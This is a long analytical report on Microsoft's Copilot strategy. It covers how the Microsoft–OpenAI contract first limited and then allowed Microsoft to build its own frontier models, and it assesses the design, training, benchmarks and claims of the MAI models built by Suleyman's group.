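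Microsoft could settle much of this with data it already has. In 2025 administrators had to opt in before their staff could use Anthropic's models, so Microsoft could compare Copilot use at companies that opted in with use at similar companies that did not. The companies that opted in may already have been keener on AI, which could skew the comparison. Microsoft could also publish the average price of a seat, the number of seats sold through E7, and how often E7 users open Copilot.

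Copilot's market share can help separate its own gains from growth in the whole market. Recon Analytics found that in January, 11.5 percent of people who paid for a chatbot mainly used Copilot. If the same survey showed a higher share now, Copilot would have grown faster than its rivals, and general demand for AI would not fully explain its growth. If the share were the same or lower, that would suggest Copilot had grown mostly because the market had.

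The combined app is the best test of the reorganization, because it is the clearest product of the merger and Microsoft released it on phones a month before computers. If phone use rises from mid-August and computer use rises similarly from mid-September, that would be good evidence that merging the products made people use Copilot more. Evidence from renewals will take longer, because companies that signed one-year contracts in the spring of 2026 will decide in the spring of 2027 whether to keep paying, some of them without the discount.

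## How Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited, then allowed, its own frontier models

The better models that helped Copilot grow came mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft had the money and data centers to try to match them, but its contract with OpenAI restricted such attempts until October 2025.

### The original bargain

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $10 billion in early 2023, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. Much of that money paid for computing in Microsoft's data centers. In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its products.

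Under the terms Microsoft (2025) restated that January, its contract with OpenAI ran until 2030 and gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), including its models, in products like Copilot. OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their software, ran only on Azure. The two companies also shared revenue.

The contract had separate terms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. After that, or once the technology reached a set level of profit, Microsoft could keep using the models it had but risked losing access to all later ones. OpenAI therefore had a large financial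 interest in a decision that its own board would make.

The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself. The ban may have been broader in practice, since the companies later announced that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently. Even under a narrow ban, Microsoft would have had trouble showing that its engineers, who had worked with OpenAI's technology for years, had used none of it.

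Finally, the contract limited how large a model Microsoft could train. Developers usually measure size for this purpose by the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A team at the limit has to halve the amount of text if it doubles the number of parameters. It can still train a small model thoroughly, or a specialized one for speech or images, but it can't keep up with competitors who increase both. Neither company has published the old limit, so it is hard to tell how much the limit held Microsoft back.

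Under these terms, OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft's supply of new models by declaring AGI, and Microsoft would have had no frontier model of its own to replace them.

### Suleyman's first two years

For most of Suleyman's first two years, Microsoft AI released small or specialized models, although his team had already trained large ones at Inflection. Microsoft AI's largest public attempt at a general-purpose model was MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, when some competitors had clusters of more than 100,000.

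The contract wasn't the only reason Microsoft held back from building frontier models. In April 2025 Suleyman told CNBC that it was cheaper to stay three to six months behind the leading models than to compete with them directly. The contract may have influenced what he said, but the reasoning was sound, because Microsoft already had OpenAI's models and a slightly worse one of its own would have added little to Copilot.

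Suleyman announced the superintelligence team within two weeks of the October 2025 agreement. He could hardly have planned it in that time, so he had probably been waiting for the contract to allow it.

### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the change as part of a new agreement, which it announced on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

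Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 percent, which it valued at about $135 billion, implying a value of $500 billion for OpenAI. The stake had been 32.5 percent before OpenAI's latest funding rounds. It shrank further as OpenAI raised more money, to about 25 percent according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to regulators. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion in OpenAI and promised another $1.1 billion.

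Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now lasted through 2032, two years longer than before, and covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could no longer withhold its best models just as they became most valuable, which had been the worst danger for Copilot. The rights did not cover any consumer devices OpenAI might make.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end sooner, in 2030 or when AGI arrived, whichever came first. Under the agreement, this research included the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, as well as models meant only for research or internal use. It did not include a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it has learned) or the code for running and fine-tuning it, and Microsoft kept its rights to these. Microsoft could therefore run and adapt OpenAI's models through 2032, but would lose access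 to the methods for making new ones in 2030 at the latest.

OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The announcement did not say who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. A lot of money depended on the panel's decision, because verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, the research rights and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments.

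For Suleyman, the most important change was that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to "compute thresholds", or limits on computing. Microsoft described these as significantly larger than the systems behind the leading models of the time. The limits left plenty of room in October 2025, but the largest training runs have been growing several-fold a year, so they could constrain Microsoft before its rights to OpenAI's IP expire.

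OpenAI also gained from the agreement. It could sell products other than its API on any cloud, supply its API to American national security agencies on any cloud, and release some models with open weights, which anyone can download. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's computing business before other suppliers. OpenAI in turn promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

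### What changed in 2026

The October terms lasted six months. In February OpenAI reached a $50 billion agreement with Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the announcements did not change their October terms. But Windows Central reported that a leaked OpenAI memo described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering". Such demand gave OpenAI a strong reason to want to sell through Amazon without restrictions.

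On 27 April the two companies amended the contract. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells on Azure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

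OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The companies did not publish the cap, but The Information reported that it is $38 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). Without a cap, OpenAI could have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030, so The Information calculates a saving of $97 billion. The saving would be smaller if OpenAI grew more slowly than it hoped. OpenAI will reach the cap once it has earned $190 billion in revenue, which PitchBook (2026) expects to happen around 2028.

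The table sets these terms beside the earlier ones.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2030, with later models at risk after AGI | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft building AGI | Not with OpenAI's research | Allowed, with a size limit if it uses OpenAI's IP | Allowed; no announcement on the size limit |
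| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with a panel to verify it | Reportedly no longer relevant |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, reportedly up to $38 billion in total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | A share of revenue | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only | API mostly on Azure, other products anywhere | Anywhere, but on Azure first |

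The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone. That fits the announcement, under which OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". But the announcement does not mention the panel, the research rights or the compute thresholds, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would still lose access to OpenAI's research methods if AGI arrived before 2030, or whether a size limit still applies to models Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP. The companies have announced no later terms.

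Nadella presented the amendment as a good deal, telling investors that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's frontier models and agent products through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it" (eWeek, *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, he had asked Suleyman to concentrate on building Microsoft's own frontier models.

### Why build models it can already use

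Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models ends in 2032, and frontier models take a long time to build. Suleyman's five-year target for world-class models runs to early 2031, less than two years before the license ends. If Microsoft waited until 2030 to start building its own, it would probably have to accept whatever terms OpenAI offered for a renewal.

OpenAI also competes with Microsoft for customers. It sells ChatGPT to the same companies that buy Copilot, and since April it can also sell them its models through Amazon or Google, so Copilot can't stand out by having those models. The competition also causes friction when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mainly to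 use OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's own models would do much less to reduce its financial dependence on OpenAI. OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026, or about 7 percent. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it accounted for $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11 percent and more than Xbox or Windows and devices. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that puts OpenAI's share of its AI revenue at around 70 percent. Microsoft earns this money mainly by renting computing to OpenAI, so this revenue would remain at risk even if Copilot used no OpenAI models.

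Another common argument for Microsoft training its own models is that it has limited control over other companies' models. Anthropic owns its models and decides how they behave. Microsoft has more control over OpenAI's models because it has rights to the weights and the fine-tuning code, but it can't choose their pre-training text, their size or when the next one comes out. If it builds on OpenAI's weights, the compute thresholds may also apply. This gives Suleyman a good reason to train base models from scratch, despite the expense. Microsoft also hopes that its own models will be cheaper to run.

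### If models are interchangeable

The main argument against Microsoft building its own frontier models is that good models are becoming interchangeable. If several companies sell models that do the same work, they have to compete on price, and Microsoft can let them pay for pre-training. It could also rent scarce chips to customers instead of using them for training. Microsoft already buys from both OpenAI and Anthropic and owns shares in both.

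Nadella made much of this case himself on the July 2026 earnings call, telling investors that "every model is substitutable" in the system Microsoft was building. The system depends on a harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and runs it through the steps of a task. Microsoft keeps the harness, the memory of earlier work and the customer's information separate from the model, so it can switch to a better or cheaper model without losing any of them. Nadella said Copilot already works this way.

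He also argued that no company should depend on a single model, citing a recent incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said one model might refuse a request that another would accept, and a company may need a second model to fix problems caused by the first. This is a good reason for a company to use several suppliers, but they don't have to include Microsoft.

But being able to swap models does not make them equally good, as Microsoft had found when it added Anthropic's models to Copilot. Nadella also reported that the number of customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since the start of the year, and they would have little reason to use several if any one model would do.

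Interchangeability also makes Microsoft's own models more useful, because the company can give them the easy tasks and send the hard ones to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Nadella described this mix on the same call and said Microsoft was speeding up development of its own models.

Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to build some models of its own, since even modest ones can handle routine work. It has less reason to spend enough to reach the frontier while OpenAI and Anthropic are both willing to sell it their models. The main reason to do so is that after 2032 Microsoft will need either another agreement with OpenAI or a replacement. Suleyman's models don't have to beat OpenAI's by then, but they have to be good enough for Microsoft to credibly threaten to leave.

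## The models Suleyman's group has built

Suleyman's group has trained two large base models from scratch, and Microsoft says the second predicts text about as well as the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is quick progress for a team whose contract kept it from building frontier models until October 2025. But OpenAI was already selling better models when Suleyman made the comparison, and Microsoft's best finished general-purpose model is still MAI-Thinking-1, from June. Most of the group's other releases do one job, such as transcribing speech or writing code.

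### Speech and images first

In spring 2026 Microsoft began offering three of the group's models through Foundry, according to IntuitionLabs. MAI-Transcribe-1 turns speech into text in 25 languages, MAI-Voice-1 reads text aloud and MAI-Image-2 generates images. These were sensible models to start with because models of these types are usually much smaller than frontier language models, and Microsoft could use them straight away in products such as Teams and PowerPoint.

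Microsoft did not make the base model for every MAI model. *MAI (Microsoft)*, on systems-analysis.ru, lists an earlier MAI model that was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with further training by Microsoft. The models that followed in June were a clearer test of what the group could do by itself.

### Seven models in June

Microsoft announced seven models at its Build conference on 2 June. The table lists the main claims from Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of the group's keynote. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects.

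| Model | What it does | Microsoft's main claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 and a faster Flash version | Makes and edits images | Second place on public leaderboards |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turns speech into text | Lowest average error across 43 languages |
| MAI-Voice-2 and a faster Flash version | Turns text into speech | Natural speech in 15 languages |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasons through hard problems | 53% on SWE-Bench Pro |
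| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Writes code | 51% on SWE-Bench Pro |

Some of these claims are weaker than they sound. The image ranking comes from Arena, a site where people choose between two pictures without knowing which model made each one. MAI-Image-2.5 scored 1403 for editing, and Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 1389. On Arena's scale, a 14-point gap means people would prefer Microsoft's picture about 52 percent of the time.

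The group called MAI-Transcribe-1.5 the best transcription model in the world. It had the lowest average error of the models tested, but it came first in only 18 of the 43 languages. The Google model in the comparison was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model built to be cheap.

MAI-Code-1-Flash has 5 billion parameters, a seventh of the number MAI-Thinking-1 uses at a time, yet it scored only about two points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The score comes from Microsoft's own testing system, but it suggests that a small model with the right training can do a lot of ordinary programming.

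### The design of MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is the group's first reasoning model, meaning it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes in unusual detail how the team built it. The model is built on MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion parameters.

For each token, MAI-Base-1 uses only about 35 billion of its 962 billion parameters, or 3.6 percent, whereas an ordinary language model uses all of its parameters. Half of the model's 78 layers each contain 512 small networks called experts, and in each of these layers a component called a router picks the 8 experts that look most useful for the token. The computer still has to keep all 962 billion parameters in memory, but it does only about as much arithmetic as it would for a model with 35 billion.

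The team also reduced the computation needed for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. In five of every six layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, about a page of text, while in the sixth it covers all earlier tokens. The finished model can handle up to 256,000 tokens at once, about the length of a 600-page document.

Pre-training covered 30 trillion tokens and ran on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives the computing it took:

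6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The team reports using about 20 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. Low utilization is a typical problem at this scale because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At that rate, the run would have taken about 18 days without interruptions.

Two shorter stages followed, which the team calls mid-training. The first added 3.4 trillion tokens and extended the length of text the model could handle from 16,000 tokens to 64,000. The second added 150 billion tokens and extended the length to 256,000. In both stages the team chose better-quality text and increased the share of science and mathematics. These stages bring the total to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

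### What the model read

More than half of the pre-training text was computer code. The table gives each source's share and the average number of times its text was used in training. An average below one means the team had more text from that source than it used.

| Source | Share of training text | Times read |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 2.2 |
| Science, technology and engineering | 15.8% | 2.2 |
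| General web pages | 14.9% | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 5.3 |
| PDFs from the web | 4.7% | 0.5 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 1.7 |
| Other text in many languages | 1.6% | 0.1 |

This mixture suits a model for programmers, but it is a less obvious choice for Copilot, which people all over the world use for emails and reports. Other languages were clearly a low priority, although the last row understates their share of the training data because the science and code categories also contain some text in them.

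Microsoft advertises its training data as "clean". At Build, the group described a "commercially licenced data lineage", which a customer could take to mean that Microsoft had paid for all of it. The technical report says the data includes both licensed and publicly available text, including web pages, public code and books. Microsoft's crawler does not copy websites that opt out, but that is different from having a licence for the sites it does copy. Microsoft has not published the full list of sources.

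Microsoft AI makes the stronger claim that MAI-Thinking-1 did not learn from other companies' models. Developers often train a new model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Microsoft AI left text written by language models out of pre-training and tried to remove it from the web pages it collected, though some must have remained. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* argues that the group cannot fully understand a model's behavior without knowing what shaped it. Avoiding distillation also fits Microsoft's aim of relying less on OpenAI.

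Bouchard points out that Microsoft's claim is narrower than "no synthetic data". In later training, the team used the model's own earlier answers and some artificial practice environments. It also used a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba to find near-duplicate documents and OpenAI's published tokenizer to split the text into tokens. Neither tool generated any of the training text, so Microsoft's claim holds. Using OpenAI's tokenizer proved useful later, when Suleyman wanted to compare his models with OpenAI's.

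### How the group tests a design change

Microsoft AI tests ideas on small models and estimates whether they would still help on a large one, because it can't train a trillion-parameter model for every idea. It measures the results with a number called the loss.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Better predictions lower the loss, which would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one half.

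The group measures loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, which it keeps out of the training data, and combines the results into one score. Code counts for 50 percent of that score, so the group's comparisons between designs depend mainly on how well each one predicts code. Science and mathematics count for 17.5 percent each, general knowledge for 10 percent and languages for 5 percent.

Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the group converts them into computing. First it trains a series of models of increasing size on the current design, the baseline, and fits a curve to their losses:

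L = A × C^(−a) + E

L is the loss and C is the computing used in training. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks as computing grows, and the exponent a determines how quickly.

Next the group trains a model with the proposed change and records its loss. It uses the curve to find how much computing the baseline would need to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by the computing the new model used gives the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30 percent more computing to match the new model's loss.

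If a is 0.05 and the new design's reducible loss is 2 percent lower than the baseline's with equal computing, the baseline needs 0.98^(−1/0.05), or about 1.5, times as much computing to catch up, even though a 2 percent difference looks trivial on a chart. If a were 0.1, it would need only about 1.2 times as much, so the method depends on fitting the curve well.

One choice the team tested this way was the number of experts. Going from 256 experts to 512 gave a gain of about 1.19, and 1,024 gave about 1.35. The team settled on 512 because more experts make a model harder to train and run. The team also measures gains in training time. It rejected a layout with experts in every layer because that layout ran more slowly on Microsoft's machines than the team's own, even though it needed slightly fewer operations.

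Results from small models don't always hold for large ones. In an earlier generation, the team compared a training mixture with extra science text against one with extra code. In small models, the science mixture gave a lower loss on science questions. The team then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens each, and halfway through, the code mixture overtook the science mixture on science. The team suspects that two highly repetitive sources in the science mixture helped the small models but gave the large one too little new material.

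By the same rule of thumb, the two runs together took almost nine-tenths as much computing as the pre-training of MAI-Base-1. The team learned from them to give more weight to how a mixture's results change as the models grow.

The finished base model, MAI-Base-1, did well against others of its size. Microsoft AI compared it with four base models that anyone can download, on four collections of text. It beat Google's Gemma 4, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot and DeepSeek's V3.2 on all four collections. It lost on all four, by 1 to 2 percent, to DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro, which has 40 percent more active parameters. The comparison left out the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because outsiders usually can't see the probabilities needed to calculate their loss.

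### Learning to reason

The team used reinforcement learning to turn MAI-Base-1 into a reasoning model. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely.

For each problem, the model first writes 16 answers. If almost none or nearly all are right, the team drops the problem because the model would learn little from it. Otherwise the model writes 128 answers in total, and the team keeps the problem if between 10 and 80 percent are right.

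The team scores each answer relative to the others in its group by subtracting the group's average mark from the answer's mark and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the marks vary. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 10 percent of the answers are right, each right answer scores +3. If 80 percent are right, each scores only +0.5. The model therefore learns most from solving problems it usually gets wrong.

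The team first capped the model's output at 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the cap until it reached 128,000. It also penalized length, more heavily on easy problems, so that the model would not write at length about simple arithmetic.

Early training runs sometimes collapsed after tiny numerical differences built up between the software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained the model on them. Going back to a recent saved copy often didn't help, because it was already damaged. The team collected about a million of the model's own successful answers, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them and continued from there. The same method let the team move to a newer base model without losing what the old one had learned.

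The team trained three specialist models in parallel, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then taught a single model to imitate all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

### How good MAI-Thinking-1 is

The headline results are 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, and 87.7 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. At Build, Microsoft described the SWE-Bench Pro score as "right alongside" that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model than the one it chose for its overall comparison.

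The AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high school students. It does not separate the best models well, because a score of 97 percent on its 30 questions leaves almost no room for improvement. Microsoft's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, gives the score as 95.9 percent, a difference of a third of a question.

A more serious worry is that the answers to the 2025 contest were online before Microsoft AI finished collecting its web pages that September. The team filters out known test questions but admits that its filters are imperfect. However, MAI-Thinking-1 still scored 94.5 percent on the 2026 contest, which was held after the team had stopped collecting web text, so leaked answers can't explain much of its ability.

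Microsoft also paid for a blind comparison in which professional human raters at Surge, a company that evaluates AI models, judged answers from MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 side by side. According to AI Tools Insight, the comparison covered 1,276 tasks, some with a single request and others with a longer conversation.

At Build, the group announced that the raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 for overall quality. The product page describes the same kind of test as showing "parity". Both could be fair if the lead was small. With 1,276 tasks, chance alone could move the result by nearly three percentage points either way, so a model that won 52 percent of them might be no better than its rival. The result was still good for a first reasoning model, although Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-range line, below Opus.

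At launch, Microsoft let only selected customers try MAI-Thinking-1. It later opened a public preview in Foundry, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

### Training small models for one job

The group's work on MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small model, may be more useful for Copilot. Over the summer, the group trained the model further for particular products, using practice environments that imitate real work. In an Excel environment, for instance, the model edits a workbook and receives a score for the result.

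Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reported in July that the Excel version performed about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in the live product. Microsoft didn't claim this for rarer tasks, which probably include the hardest ones. But if most requests are simple, a small model that handles them well could take over much of Copilot's work in Excel.

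Microsoft sells the same service to other companies under the name Frontier Tuning. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* explains that the model is trained on the customer's own records of how its staff do a job, and that the customer controls the resulting model. At Build, the group announced that a version tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey had beaten GPT-5.5 on the firm's own tasks. GPT-5.5 had presumably not had the same training on McKinsey's work, so the result is weak evidence of general ability, but it does show why a customer might want a model it can change.

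### MAI-Base-2 and the claim to have beaten OpenAI

Microsoft AI announced a second base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (2026). It is also a mixture of experts, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. The team trained it in 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

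If the chips ran at 20 percent of their theoretical speed, as they did for MAI-Base-1, those figures suggest that pre-training took roughly 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, four times as many as before, and that the model read about 55 trillion tokens.

At a staff meeting the same day, Suleyman said that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had code-named Spud, and that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing power. Business Insider reported his remarks, and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) describes that report in detail, in Chinese. Suleyman said the comparison was private and relied on technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models. The test measured how well each model predicted patterns in data.

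Microsoft's contract gives it rights to OpenAI's models, including their weights, so it could calculate the loss directly for this comparison, which almost nobody else outside OpenAI could do.

The claim about computing is harder to check, because OpenAI doesn't normally publish how much it uses. If Suleyman was right and the estimate above is close, OpenAI used about 10²⁶ operations to train Spud. Even then, the saving would not prove that Microsoft has the better researchers, because training methods improve quickly and a later model should need less computing to reach the same level. GPT-5.6 was already in use in July, so OpenAI must have finished pre-training its base model months before Microsoft finished MAI-Base-2.

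Suleyman also told staff that MAI-Base-2 needed only a twelfth as much computing as an unnamed DeepSeek model. He probably meant that DeepSeek's design would need twelve times the computing to match MAI-Base-2's loss. That is possible, but it depends on extrapolating DeepSeek's scaling curve a long way. He is very unlikely to have meant the total computing used to train V4 Pro, the best DeepSeek model the group had tested in June. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so to use twelve times as much computing as MAI-Base-2 it would have to have been trained on about 20 times as much text, or more than a quadrillion tokens.

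Investors were unmoved. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, wrote that the market "barely flinched".

### The score on OpenAI's test

Five weeks later Suleyman published a figure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies report how well their base models predict text, and eventually agree on limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most modern AI techniques simply harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of text. Log-perplexity, the measure OpenAI published, is the same quantity as the loss that Suleyman's group uses.

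Suleyman replied the same day. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft had tested MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's evaluation text, and it scored 0.819. Suleyman described this as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (Faisal, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, 2026). The table compares this score with the OpenAI figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical probability that the model assigned to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

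| Base model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |

"In the same ballpark" is a weaker claim than the one Suleyman made to his staff in October. If MAI-Base-2 had clearly done better on OpenAI's text, he would presumably have mentioned it. The claims may differ because Microsoft used different text in its private comparison. A model trained mostly on code, for example, will do better on a test that contains a lot of code. The safest reading is that the two base models are about equal.

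Suleyman said the numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts text into shorter pieces lowers the score by making each piece easier to predict, without making the model any better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (TheZvi, 2026) notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer, so their figures may not be on quite the same scale.

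The comparison has two other weaknesses. OpenAI admits that its collection of test text is small. OpenAI kept that text out of its own training data, but some of it could be in Microsoft's, which would make MAI-Base-2 look better than it is. Neither problem is likely to be large enough to make a poor model look good.

### What text prediction leaves out

Two base models with equal scores can become finished products of different quality. TheZvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and nearly all of that progress came from later training, especially teaching models to reason.

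Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who helped discover how loss falls as computing increases, made a similar objection in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's scores but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limits on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's proposal for limits, but his criticism of the measure also applies to Suleyman's claim.

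Pachocki's case is strongest for recent models. OpenAI's scores improved sharply in 2026, during the same period as its breakthroughs in mathematics. A good base model seems to make later training more productive. MAI-Base-2 is therefore a strong starting point for Microsoft, but the group has much less experience than OpenAI with later training, which it first attempted with MAI-Thinking-1.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also no longer OpenAI's strongest model. By the end of September, two weeks before the staff meeting, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol five points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its index of general ability, and Astra one point above that. Suleyman's wording was accurate because he named the model he was comparing, but headlines saying Microsoft had beaten OpenAI were inaccurate.

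Under the efficiency-gain formula, with the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, moving from 0.819 to 0.76 would take roughly 4.5 times as much computing with the same design. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate treats the whole loss as reducible, or lower, if the real exponent is larger. Microsoft increased its computing by about that much between its first two base models, so it could plausibly close the gap with its next model, though OpenAI will keep improving its models too.

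### The November models

On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft released seven more models. They were again mostly specialists, and Microsoft marketed them on price as much as on ability. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) includes these four:

- MAI Code 2, which Microsoft says reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol and 96 percent of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.
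- MAI Code 2 Flash, a smaller version that it says matches GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.
- MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which looks for security flaws in software and, by Microsoft's account, beats GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark called CyberGymE2E.
- MAI Image 2.7, the latest image model.

The group's range now also includes MAI-Realtime-1, which holds spoken conversations.

A model with 96 percent of another model's quality can fail much more often. If Opus 5.5 solved 95 of 100 tasks, such a model would solve 91, so it would fail nine times instead of five. The extra failures would probably be on the hardest tasks. Results also vary between tests. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes a "cliff" in MAI Code 2's performance on SWE-Atlas, another programming benchmark.

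Like the results in Excel, MAI Cyber 2 Flash's win over GPT-6 Astra is believable because a model trained for one narrow job can match a much larger general model at that job. The win is not evidence that Microsoft's security model is close to Astra in anything else.

### How close Microsoft is to the best models

Microsoft is now competitive in transcription, images and inexpensive coding models, but still well behind in general-purpose reasoning. In mid-November its reasoning model was still MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft had compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 five months earlier. The best evidence of that model's mathematical ability comes from high-school contests. Microsoft also credits it with a gold-medal score on one of these, the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

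OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. Astra has also helped mathematicians solve problems that had been open for years. In November OpenAI followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends for customers' hardest projects.

A reasoning model trained from MAI-Base-2 would be a fairer comparison. If Microsoft's later training is as good as its pre-training appears to be, that model should come close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to Copilot's users months ago. Microsoft would still need OpenAI or Anthropic for the hardest work in Copilot.

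## What Copilot costs to run, and how Microsoft's own models could lower it

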